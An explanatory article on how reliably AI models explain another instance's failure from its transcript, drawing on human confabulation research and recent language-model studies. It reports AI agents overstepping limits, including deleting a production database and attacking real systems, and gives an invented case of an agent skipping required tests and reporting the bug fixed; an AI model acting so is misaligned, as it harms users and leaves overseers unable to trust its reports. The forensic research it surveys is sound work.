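# How reliable are AI explanations of another instance's failure, made from its transcript?

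## What is being asked when one AI instance explains another's failure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database, to work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Agents sometimes fail, for example by skipping a check that the user asked for, reporting work they never did, or deleting something that mattered. The people responsible want to know why, and because a single run can contain well over a thousand actions, they often give the record to a language model and ask it to explain the failure. That model may be the one that failed, a second copy of it, or a different model. It usually gives a fluent answer, but researchers disagree about how often such answers identify the real cause.

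### Instances, contexts and transcripts

A language model's weights are the numbers set by training, and every copy of the model uses the same ones. An instance is one run of those weights on its own text. Two runs of the same model, or of close versions of it, are sibling instances, and they may have been given entirely different text. People use one name, such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT", for all of these. *The Artificial Self* distinguishes the weights, the conversation instance and the persona, which is the character that prompting and training produce. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to something bound to a conversation thread rather than to the abstract model. The instance is the relevant unit for explaining a failure, because one run went wrong and others with the same weights may have gone fine.

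An instance can draw only on its weights and its context, which consists of the instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output, up to a maximum length. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, compares this context to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data the model learned from. Nothing passes from one instance's context to another's unless a person or a program copies it there. An instance asked to explain another's failure therefore has no memory of it and knows about it only from the text the questioner supplies.

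That text is the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the word for a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. It is the closest thing in the transcript to a statement of the model's reasons, but it can be missing. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software around older Claude models drops their earlier reasoning once a new user message arrives. Long runs may also go through compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier part of the conversation. So an agent asked "why did you do that?" a minute later may be looking at its own actions without the reasoning that led to them.

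Every transcript also lacks the model's internal states, the large arrays of numbers it computes to produce each word. An activation-reading tool turns those numbers into words or labeled features.

### Who gives the explanation

The simplest way to ask for an explanation is to continue the failed run with a follow-up question. Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, did this in April 2026, after a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and its backups. Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent said it had acted on its own to "fix" a credential mismatch and should have asked first. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes more of the reply, including the line "I guessed instead of verifying." Most of the reply lists the rules the agent broke, which describes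 what was wrong with the action but doesn't explain why this run broke them. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, and an apology is the obvious reply to an angry customer's question.

Investigators use a more controlled version of the follow-up question. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined cases in which Claude models had attacked real outside systems during exercises whose prompts said there was no internet access. Anthropic cut each transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's reply. The model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

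Alternatively, someone opens a new conversation with the same model and pastes in the transcript as a document. This fresh sibling has the same weights and a different context, which can be enough to change how it reads the same evidence. Anthropic showed separate instances of Claude Mythos 5 the tool outputs from that model's incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real one. The instance in the incident had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. (The siblings saw isolated outputs. A sibling that read the whole transcript would also read the original's arguments for believing in a simulation, and might accept them.)

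A different model can read the transcript instead, and real investigations sometimes mix the arrangements. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of the report's LessWrong copy objected that the researchers had analyzed the transcripts with a model responsible for some of the bad behavior, and had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity. If so, the model they used was explaining the behavior of other instances of itself in some cases, but of a different model in most.

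These arrangements differ in what the explainer could know. In a continued run, the model's answer builds on internal states that the same weights compute from the same text in the same position. If someone pastes that text into a new conversation, it no longer appears as the model's own output, and both the surrounding instructions and the internal states are different. If models have any privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks, it is most likely to appear in a continued run. A different model reading the transcript has no such access to the model that failed.

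### What "why did it fail?" can mean

Sometimes the questioner wants to know which step went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *AgentRx* (2026) asks a model to determine "why the agent failed" from a numbered transcript, but the model must answer with a step number and a category, such as inventing information or misreading a tool's output. In the version printed in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), the explainer also receives the sequence of actions the agent should have taken. Identifying the step requires the transcript and some standard for a correct run.

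Someone who wants to prevent a repeat of a failure usually needs to know which feature of the prompt or environment produced the behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, use the word "explanation" only for claims of this sort, which experiments on behavior can test, and not for claims about internal computation or training data. In one of their cases, the model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the parameters were renamed from max and min to a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. A sharp reader might have suspected that the parameter names mattered, but it took the experiment to show it.

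A third meaning concerns what the model believed or aimed at. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics (the investigation of why a model took a concerning action), calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if it caused harm without realizing it. Either can produce the same act, so describing the act doesn't show which it was. An investigator needs several kinds of evidence: what the model wrote while acting, how its behavior shifts when the situation changes, and perhaps what activation-reading tools detect. The essay also warns that a model may not have a single coherent motive. Anthropic's handling of its own incidents shows how an answer of this kind can go wrong. In July 2026 the company said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed, as they had written,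 that the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. Edits that made it more apparent that the internet was real had changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation, but had not clearly changed what it did until the evidence became unambiguous.

Finally, "why" can mean what in training made the model like this. The transcript of a failed run can describe the behavior but can't help answer that question. The evidence comes from changing the training data and training again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a harmful behavior that emerges in the OLMo 2 models during a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers ranked the training examples, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, repeated that stage, and measured harmful responses on 120 held-out prompts. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial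 model. Even Anthropic, which has the data, found no single root cause when it looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that readers tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it. Such an explanation is called confabulation when its author has no access to the causes and does not intend to deceive.

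Nobody can compare an explanation directly with the true process, so researchers test what it implies. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a test must be able to refute the explanation, and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation may name one real influence and miss a larger one.

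The usual test is a counterfactual edit, which changes one part of the prompt, transcript or environment to see whether the behavior changes. Models choose words partly at random, so a single rerun without the failure proves little. The test is therefore combined with resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point to measure how often the behavior occurs. Rerunning an agent also requires more than its transcript. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists file system snapshots as a minimum and notes that live outside services may be impossible to replay, in which case a language model might have to simulate their responses.

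To grade explainers, researchers need ground truth, a cause they know independently of what the explainer says. They can plant the cause themselves, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did in *AuditBench* by building 56 models with hidden behaviors that the models do not disclose when asked directly. They can also measure what causes a behavior. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim that an edit changes a behavior as true if the edit moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They treat their own written explanations as less reliable than these measurements, since they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong.

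### An invented example

The following case is made up. A user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates, run the full test suite and then commit the change, and mentions that the release goes out this afternoon. The agent edits the file and calls the test tool, which returns an error saying that the test runner timed out. The agent writes that the runner is unavailable and the change is small, commits the fix without testing it, and reports the bug as fixed. A sibling then receives the transcript and the question of why the agent skipped the tests. It could answer in any of these ways:

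- The agent took the error to mean that testing was impossible just then, and saw no way to follow the instruction.
- The remark about the release led the agent to put speed ahead of checking.
- The agent doubted its own fix and used the error as an excuse not to find out.

All of these explanations fit the whole transcript. They also place the error at the same step, so an explainer could get full marks for failure attribution and still be wrong about the cause.

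An investigator could distinguish these three explanations by editing the tool's error message. Suppose the new message says that the main runner is down, but that a backup can run the full suite in forty minutes or a quick partial check in one. An agent that had thought testing was impossible should now run the full suite, as the user asked. An agent in a hurry should choose the one-minute check, and an agent avoiding bad news should run neither. The investigator would resample perhaps thirty times with the original error and thirty with the new one, and compare how often each behavior occurs. Offering two ways to test also reminds the agent to test, and the reminder alone might reduce the skipping. A further version with the reminder but no backup runner would check for that.

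The warning-shot essay describes a similar real experiment. Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly instructed to use only one specified tool, but it broke that instruction when the tool was corrupted. This looked like it might be deliberate deception. The behavior disappeared once the instructions also covered what to do if the tool did not work.

### Where the views part

Some researchers hold that explainers confabulate, giving the account that usually goes with such a failure. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six models accounted for misjudging writers' ages, calls self-explanation after the fact "a genre of plausible text generation". Others think that a careful reader can recover causes from a transcript. Mayne and colleagues offer support for this view, finding that models' explanations of themselves help observers predict what those models do. A third view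 is that any explanation is a hypothesis until an experiment tests it. *Model Incrimination* bases its method on this view, reading the chain of thought for candidate causes and then changing the environment to test them.

The disagreement comes down to a few points:

- How much of the cause is in the text. Careful reading can find a misleading parameter name, but perhaps not a habit from training that no one wrote down.
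- Whether it helps the explainer to be the same model. It might have privileged access, or it might simply find the same mistakes reasonable.
- How far to trust the failed run's own chain of thought, which may be the best evidence available or may be the source of the error.
- Which "why" an explainer has to get right. Finding the bad step is a different achievement from predicting the effect of an edit, and neither establishes a motive.
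- What to conclude when nobody can rerun the failure, and reading is all that is left.

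## The case that such explanations are invented: evidence from people

In many psychology experiments, researchers deliberately influenced people's behavior, and the people sincerely gave some other reason for it. Most of these experiments involved asking people about their own actions. In a few, researchers also asked outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. Those outsiders were in much the same position as a model reading another instance's transcript.

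### Causes people leave out and causes they add

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known collection of such evidence. It reviews other people's experiments and adds several small new ones. In one of these, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence a later task. They expected students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, on average doubling the frequency of the target answer from 10% to 20%. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

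When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. This apparent awareness didn't match the pairs' actual influence. For some target words nobody reported an effect, and for others many more students reported one than the pairs could account for.

In another study, the researchers posed as consumer surveyors and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, possibly because shoppers like to see everything before they settle. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer raised it, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. (The researchers hadn't been looking for this effect either. They had been trying to influence people by changing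 how the garments smelled, which didn't work.)

People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts had no detectable effect on the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib description said it had increased the impact. Students with shortened copies then read the missing descriptions and predicted how they would have changed the impact. These predictions were just as wrong as the other students' reports, and extremely close to them.

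A much older experiment by the psychologist Maier shows that a false cause can displace a real one in people's explanations. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, and most people never found it unaided. After several minutes Maier casually set one cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Maier had first given some people a different hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of those people credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

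Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge limits to their studies. A word pair may have been one cause among many, so a student who said "My mother uses Tide" may have named another real cause, perhaps a more important one. The people judging stockings may have denied the effect of position because it sounded foolish. The two psychologists also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong. However, most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant did matter. Their guesses about the causes were no more accurate than the participants' reports, even though they had designed the experiments.

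### Observers name the same causes

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behavior using causal theories, mostly shared across a culture, about what causes different kinds of behavior, rather than by remembering how they decided. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have considered why people generally enjoy parties without examining his own enjoyment. At most, he may have checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

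An outsider could go through the same steps, so if the proposal is right, outsiders should name the same causes as the people who acted, including the wrong ones. Latané and Darley's experiments on emergencies fit this prediction. People were less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses were present, but participants denied this influence however the researchers put the question. When the researchers described the experiments to other people, they also said that the presence of others would make no difference.

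Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more exact test. Their participants read a long file about a woman applying to work as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five things: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participants expected to meet her. Participants judged how much they liked her and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then said how each factor had affected each judgment. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked that person.

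Because the factors varied independently, the researchers could calculate each one's actual effect. In the correlations below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

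The observers largely reproduced the participants' explanations from one-line descriptions. Both groups were right about intelligence, where the observers' predictions correlated 0.98 with the true effects, slightly more than the participants' own reports did. On the other three judgments, the participants' reports had almost nothing to do with what had influenced them, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description.

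Other psychologists disputed this. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that no evidence could refute the position as stated, and that several of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalyzed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. They argued that researchers should ask when people have such access rather than whether they do. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the comparison with observers is confounded. On the intelligence ratings, participants may have reached the right answer by introspection and observers by theory, and the two groups would still agree. Agreement on a wrong answer is harder to explain that way, although both groups may have been guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear. The group mean would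 also hide a participant who had an unusual reaction to the spilled coffee and knew it.

Much of this dispute matters less for a model reading someone else's transcript, because it is about whether the participants knew more than the observers did. Neither side claims that the observers could see the participants' thoughts directly.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports by arguing that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the moment, so thinking aloud during a task is good evidence of how they are doing it. If they are asked later why they did something, the answer may depend on information they never attended to, and then they have to infer it. Nisbett and Wilson allow that reports made during a task could be accurate, since their studies don't cover people interrupted in the middle of a decision. They also grant that people have private knowledge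 of their attention, feelings and plans, but they warn against confusing an intermediate result with the process that produced it. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, reported that the pendulum idea came with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. The image may have been real and may even have helped, but it doesn't explain how the professor got from a moving cord to the solution. An agent's chain of thought, which resembles thinking aloud, could have similar gaps.

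### The speaking half of a split brain

The participants in these experiments had at least seen what influenced them. Michael Gazzaniga studied people who had to explain their own actions when information about the cause had apparently never reached the half of the brain that controls speech.

*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes Gazzaniga's tests of patients with severe epilepsy. To relieve it, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers connecting the brain's two hemispheres. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. Gazzaniga flashed words and pictures on one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the patients to move their eyes, so only one hemisphere received them. When that was the right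 hemisphere, patients couldn't name what had appeared but could pick out the matching object with their left hand.

A patient known as PS could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. The experimenters showed the words "stand up" to his right hemisphere, and he stood. Someone then asked him aloud why. His left hemisphere, which had not received the words, controlled the reply: "Oh, I needed to stretch." PS routinely came up with stories like this that made sense of what he had just done. When the experimenters showed the word "Texas" to the right hemisphere of another patient, Joe, his left hand drew a cowboy hat. According to *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, Joe's spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

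Researchers explained the stories with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that a mismatch between what people expect and what happens is stressful, and that finding a reason for the surprising action relieves the stress. Gazzaniga and others went further and proposed that healthy people also rely on an "interpreter" of this kind to maintain the sense of having a single mind. This proposal is more speculative than the observation itself.

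The separation between the hemispheres is also less complete than the early accounts suggested. *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study of a patient called DDC, cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in the visual field, and can report them in speech or with either hand. DDC's processing appeared to be split when it was automatic, but unified when the task forced the patient to be deliberate. So the speaking side of PS may have had some sign that something had appeared, though that would fall well short of knowing that it was an instruction to stand.

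The speaking hemisphere had to explain the action much as a bystander would, although it belonged to the same person and shared the same past. A sibling instance is in a similar position, except that the transcript it reads normally includes the instructions. The two cases are most alike when the transcript doesn't contain the cause, for example because compaction removed it or because it came from training.

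### Defending a choice one did not make

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet nobody was running experiments that continued it. They proposed choice blindness as a way to do so. The earlier experiments could generally show only that the reasons a group gave didn't match the causes of the group's behavior. In a choice blindness experiment, the experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose and can then catch that individual giving a reason that cannot be true.

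Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran the first full experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The participant pointed, the experimenter laid the cards down and slid one across the table, and on some trials the participant then picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a second card, hidden behind the first and showing the other face, to trick the participant into picking up a picture of the woman they had just rejected.

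The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter had performed it badly. In the remaining 354 swapped trials, participants noticed only 46 swaps (13%) as they happened. Interviews afterward raised the total to no more than 26%, even though the interviewers eventually revealed the trick and let anyone who then reported a suspicion look through the pictures for switched faces. Participants who could take as long as they liked noticed more swaps. Participants noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

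Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped, which allowed a comparison. Raters who didn't know which choices had been swapped scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference. Participants were no more likely to be unable to give a reason for a swapped choice, they didn't laugh more, and their explanations were about as long. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of the explanations for swapped choices. Some of these explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, as if someone who had picked a blond woman had said it was for her dark hair. Others fit only the face the person had actually chosen, so some trace of the original decision remained.

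Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful explanation is what needs to be argued for, but their data don't show this, because they knew which face each person had chosen but not why. A reason given for a swapped choice can be plainly false, but the experiment can't show whether a reason given for an untouched choice is true or invented. The participants also had no reason to suspect a swap, and the researchers had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them.

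The same team had found the effect in three smaller computer-based experiments. Participants noticed 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's. In the last experiment, eye tracking confirmed that people had looked at the pictures before and after choosing. Researchers have since adapted the swap to language models, whose earlier answers are easy to edit.

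An experiment by Goethals and Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson recount, suggests that people can lose track of their political opinions too. Those ought to be firmer than a preference between two strangers' photographs, which may be too trivial to remember. The experimenters recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to racially integrate schools. One to two weeks later, they put the students into discussion groups. Each group had three students who agreed with one another and a fourth who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued the opposite side. Most of the students who had favored busing ended up opposing it, and the original opponents became much more moderate.

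The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that their answers could be checked against the original forms. On average, the former supporters recalled having opposed busing. Students who had not been through the discussion remembered their opinions accurately. Nobody reported that the discussion had changed their mind, and most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought. These students didn't know their opinion had changed, so they could hardly have named what changed it.

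### When an outsider's explanation is right

An observer can be right about another mind without having access to it. The observers in the job-applicant study did very well on judgments of intelligence because they had learned from their culture what makes a person seem intelligent. They had no comparable guide to the other judgments. Earlier research had found, for instance, that people rate someone more favorably when they expect to meet that person, though few would think of this as a reason for liking a stranger.

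Nisbett and Wilson describe several kinds of cause that such theories tend to leave out. Some are matters of position and order, as with the stockings. Others are things that didn't happen. A person may sense that someone dislikes them because friendly gestures are missing, and then explain the impression by something the other person did. People also expect a cause to be about as large as its effect. Insomniacs blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette before bed.

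An AI agent's failures can have causes of all these kinds. The parameter names that led Gemma-3-27B to misstate a range were a trivial detail of the code. A confusing error message might be enough to make an agent delete a production database, but it is easy to assume a larger cause, such as recklessness or bad intent. Language models have also learned their theories of behavior largely from what people have written about people, and those theories may not cover the peculiarities of language models.

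An explanation's wording does little to show whether it is right. Raters in the choice-blindness experiment judged both sets of reasons to be equally certain. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel sure of a cause when it is memorable and plausible and there are few alternatives, whether or not it had any effect.

A detailed record doesn't necessarily help either. Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo and told some of them it would make them alert and speed up their heartbeat. These participants reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, presumably because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. When the experimenters asked why they had slept better, these participants said an exam had gone well or trouble with a roommate was clearing up. An observer with a complete diary of their week would have read about the exam and the roommate, and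 could easily have given the same explanation.

Still, the observers in the job-applicant study had only a line about each factor, and a model with a full transcript may notice evidence that no general theory would suggest. Nisbett and Wilson propose a "causal theory control" to check whether an explanation uses such evidence. Earlier studies had found that clinical psychologists' and stockbrokers' accounts of how they weighed information partly matched their real decisions. Nisbett and Wilson would also ask these experts how an average colleague would weigh the same information. If those answers predict the decisions equally well, the experts may just be repeating rules they learned in training.

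An investigator could apply the same control to an AI explainer by giving one model the full transcript and another only a one-sentence description of the failure. If both name the same cause, that cause may still be correct, but the explanation isn't evidence that reading the transcript helped.

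## Whether language models defend choices they did not make

Researchers have adapted the choice-blindness experiments to language models by misinforming them about their earlier choices or asking about choices that never took place. Some critics, including Sarkar (2024) in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, think the answer is clear without any experiment, because a model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else.

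### Whether an explainer needs access to the process

Sarkar's argument rests on three premises:

- When a model explains an answer, writing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", a new series of predictions aimed at satisfying a new request.
- A true explanation would draw on whatever produced the answer, such as the training data, the model's weights or its internal states.
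- The model cannot consult any of these while it writes.

Sarkar concludes that the explanation cannot reflect the process behind the answer, "accurately or otherwise", and calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside that process. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't change this. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers checked the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them.

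The first premise is true, but the conclusion is too strong. A detective can work out why a burglar picked a particular house without access to the burglar's thoughts. A model could likewise correctly infer a cause from the text, as long as the cause left some trace there. Its explanation would then deserve as much trust as the inference does, and no more for coming from the model itself. Sarkar comes close to granting this, noting that people explain one another's behavior well enough without mentioning neurons, and that exoplanations can help users evaluate an answer.

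The third premise isn't quite right for a model that explains itself, because the internal states it computed earlier in a conversation feed into what it writes later. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with an experiment on Claude models. The experimenters gave a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random word. When they then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident. Next, they added the internal pattern for that word to the states the model had computed while reading the sentence, as if it had been thinking of the word all along. Claude Opus 4.1 then apologized less often. It tended to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no such effect. So the model's answer depended on its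 earlier states, even though the reason it gave was invented.

Another instance of the same model, reading the transcript in a new conversation, doesn't have access to the original run's internal states. Sarkar assumes a similar lack of access when models explain their own output, but the assumption fits a model explaining another instance better.

### Telling a model that it made the opposite choice

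Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested fifteen models from eight providers for choice blindness. Each model read 200 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset, picked the better response in each pair and gave its reasons. If the model had picked Response B, Wu replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. A control condition used the same wording with the correct letter, to separate the effect of the false statement from the effect of being asked again. In a third condition, Wu told the model that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider, without misstating its choice.

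Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Under social pressure, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. This figure excludes two models for which a coding error had mixed the pressure with the false statement. Wu also ran a swap experiment on 50 people, who failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Most of the models were therefore much harder to fool than people about what they had chosen, but they usually gave in to social pressure.

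The models had an advantage over the people because their earlier answer was still in their context and they only had to reread it. To see what they relied on, Wu repeated the experiment with a first answer that gave only the letter, without reasons. The letter still contradicted the false statement, but four models accepted that statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted the false statement less often, and six caught nearly every false statement with or without the reasons.

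Wu concludes that detection relies on "shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring". This is a serious criticism of a model that is supposed to know its own preferences, but it matters less for another instance, whose job is to check claims against a text. It is more worrying for investigators that some models needed more than a bare record of the choice to notice that it had been misdescribed. Agents' transcripts often record an action without the reasoning behind it, and if the investigator's question misdescribes such an action, the explainer may accept the error.

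When a model defends a choice it did not make, a reader who sees only the defense may have no reason to doubt it. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false statements about its choices. In the case it missed, it had first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After Wu credited it with choosing A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant" and criticized B for introducing a confusing tangent.

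The result on social pressure is harder to interpret. Many of these pairs have no clearly better response, and Wu's human participants agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56% of the time, so a model that changes its mind about such a pair hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The cause of an agent's failure, however, doesn't depend on an investigator's opinion. If models change their minds as easily about causes, which Wu didn't test, they will often repeat an investigator's favorite theory as a finding. Another instance might also be more willing than the original to criticize an answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models' bias toward their own earlier answers shrinks greatly when researchers credit those answers to another model.

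### When the real cause is missing from the text

Wu's models could have found the truth by rereading. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, removed that possibility by altering models' answers as they wrote them. Nineteen open models answered simple factual questions, and each time one wrote "the", Cetoli's program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "rowboat". The model had to continue from the altered text.

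Fewer than 0.1% of the replies that Cetoli's program altered mentioned that a word had been substituted. Some models commented on the odd word in up to 46% of replies, but they usually gave an innocent explanation. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" when it meant to say "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B said it had been trying to be playful. Another model attributed the word to a typing error by the user. Every model's predictions became less certain after the swaps, so the tampering had affected the computation even when the reply didn't mention it.

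These models were in a similar position to Gazzaniga's split-brain patients, whose speaking hemisphere explained actions without having received the instruction that caused them. The models had no evidence of outside interference, so they attributed the stray word to the usual causes. But the test was harsh, because the program kept replacing words while the models were commenting, and most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card.

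Larger models are better at recognizing text they did not write when someone asks them directly. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' earlier turns and asked the models whether they had written it. Some recent frontier models could often tell, and Claude Opus 4.5 never denied writing an answer that was its own in the study's main test. But when asked only to continue the conversation, models almost never questioned whether the earlier text was theirs. Some of their judgments relied on superficial signs, such as leftover formatting tags. Several models were more willing to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded.

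An investigator could therefore get a better answer by asking whether anything in the transcript looks altered or missing. A sibling asked only "why did the agent do this?" will probably look for the cause among the events in the transcript.

### Asking for the reasons behind a choice that never happened

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, about choices they had never made. Each model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov used a program to fill in that reply for the model, and later asked the model which option it had chosen.

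The models' answers were spread across all ten options, and none of them could have been a memory of an earlier choice. A model's internal state depends only on its weights and the text so far. Every game had the same text up to the word "DONE", so the model was in the same state each time, and that state couldn't contain a choice of 7 in one game and 3 in another.

In a second version, the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then put about 99.9% of their probability on 8. When Shkolnikov asked for the value listed next to that number, both models got it right in all 160 cases. So the models could keep track of a secret choice when the instructions gave them one.

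Shkolnikov also made the choice by a random draw from a model's probabilities and wrote the result into the conversation. In about 99% of cases, the model then stood by the drawn option, and its explanations matched it too. When the instructions had supplied both a choice and a reason, such as the option being even-numbered, the models repeated that reason.

The explanations matched whichever number was drawn because models predict new text from the text already in the conversation. Once the conversation contains a 7, a model asked for a reason writes one that fits 7, and the same model would have written one that fits 3 if 3 had been drawn. Neither reason can explain why this game ended in 7 and not 3, because the two games were identical until the draw.

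Suppose that an agent, resampled from the same point, skips its tests in three runs out of ten. Some feature of the prompt may explain why the agent sometimes skips them, but nothing in the text before that point explains why a particular run was one of the three, because all ten runs share that text. Another instance that reads only the failed run has no information about the seven that ran the tests, so it may give a reason that makes the failure look inevitable.

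The result also suggests a different interpretation of an earlier experiment. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick a target and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked which target the model had picked. When the targets were numbers, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns. Luo and colleagues described this as a hidden goal drifting. Shkolnikov saw similar drift when no choice had been fixed, and almost none when the choice was in the context. On this reading, GPT-4o had no hidden goal and generated an answer afresh each time it was asked.

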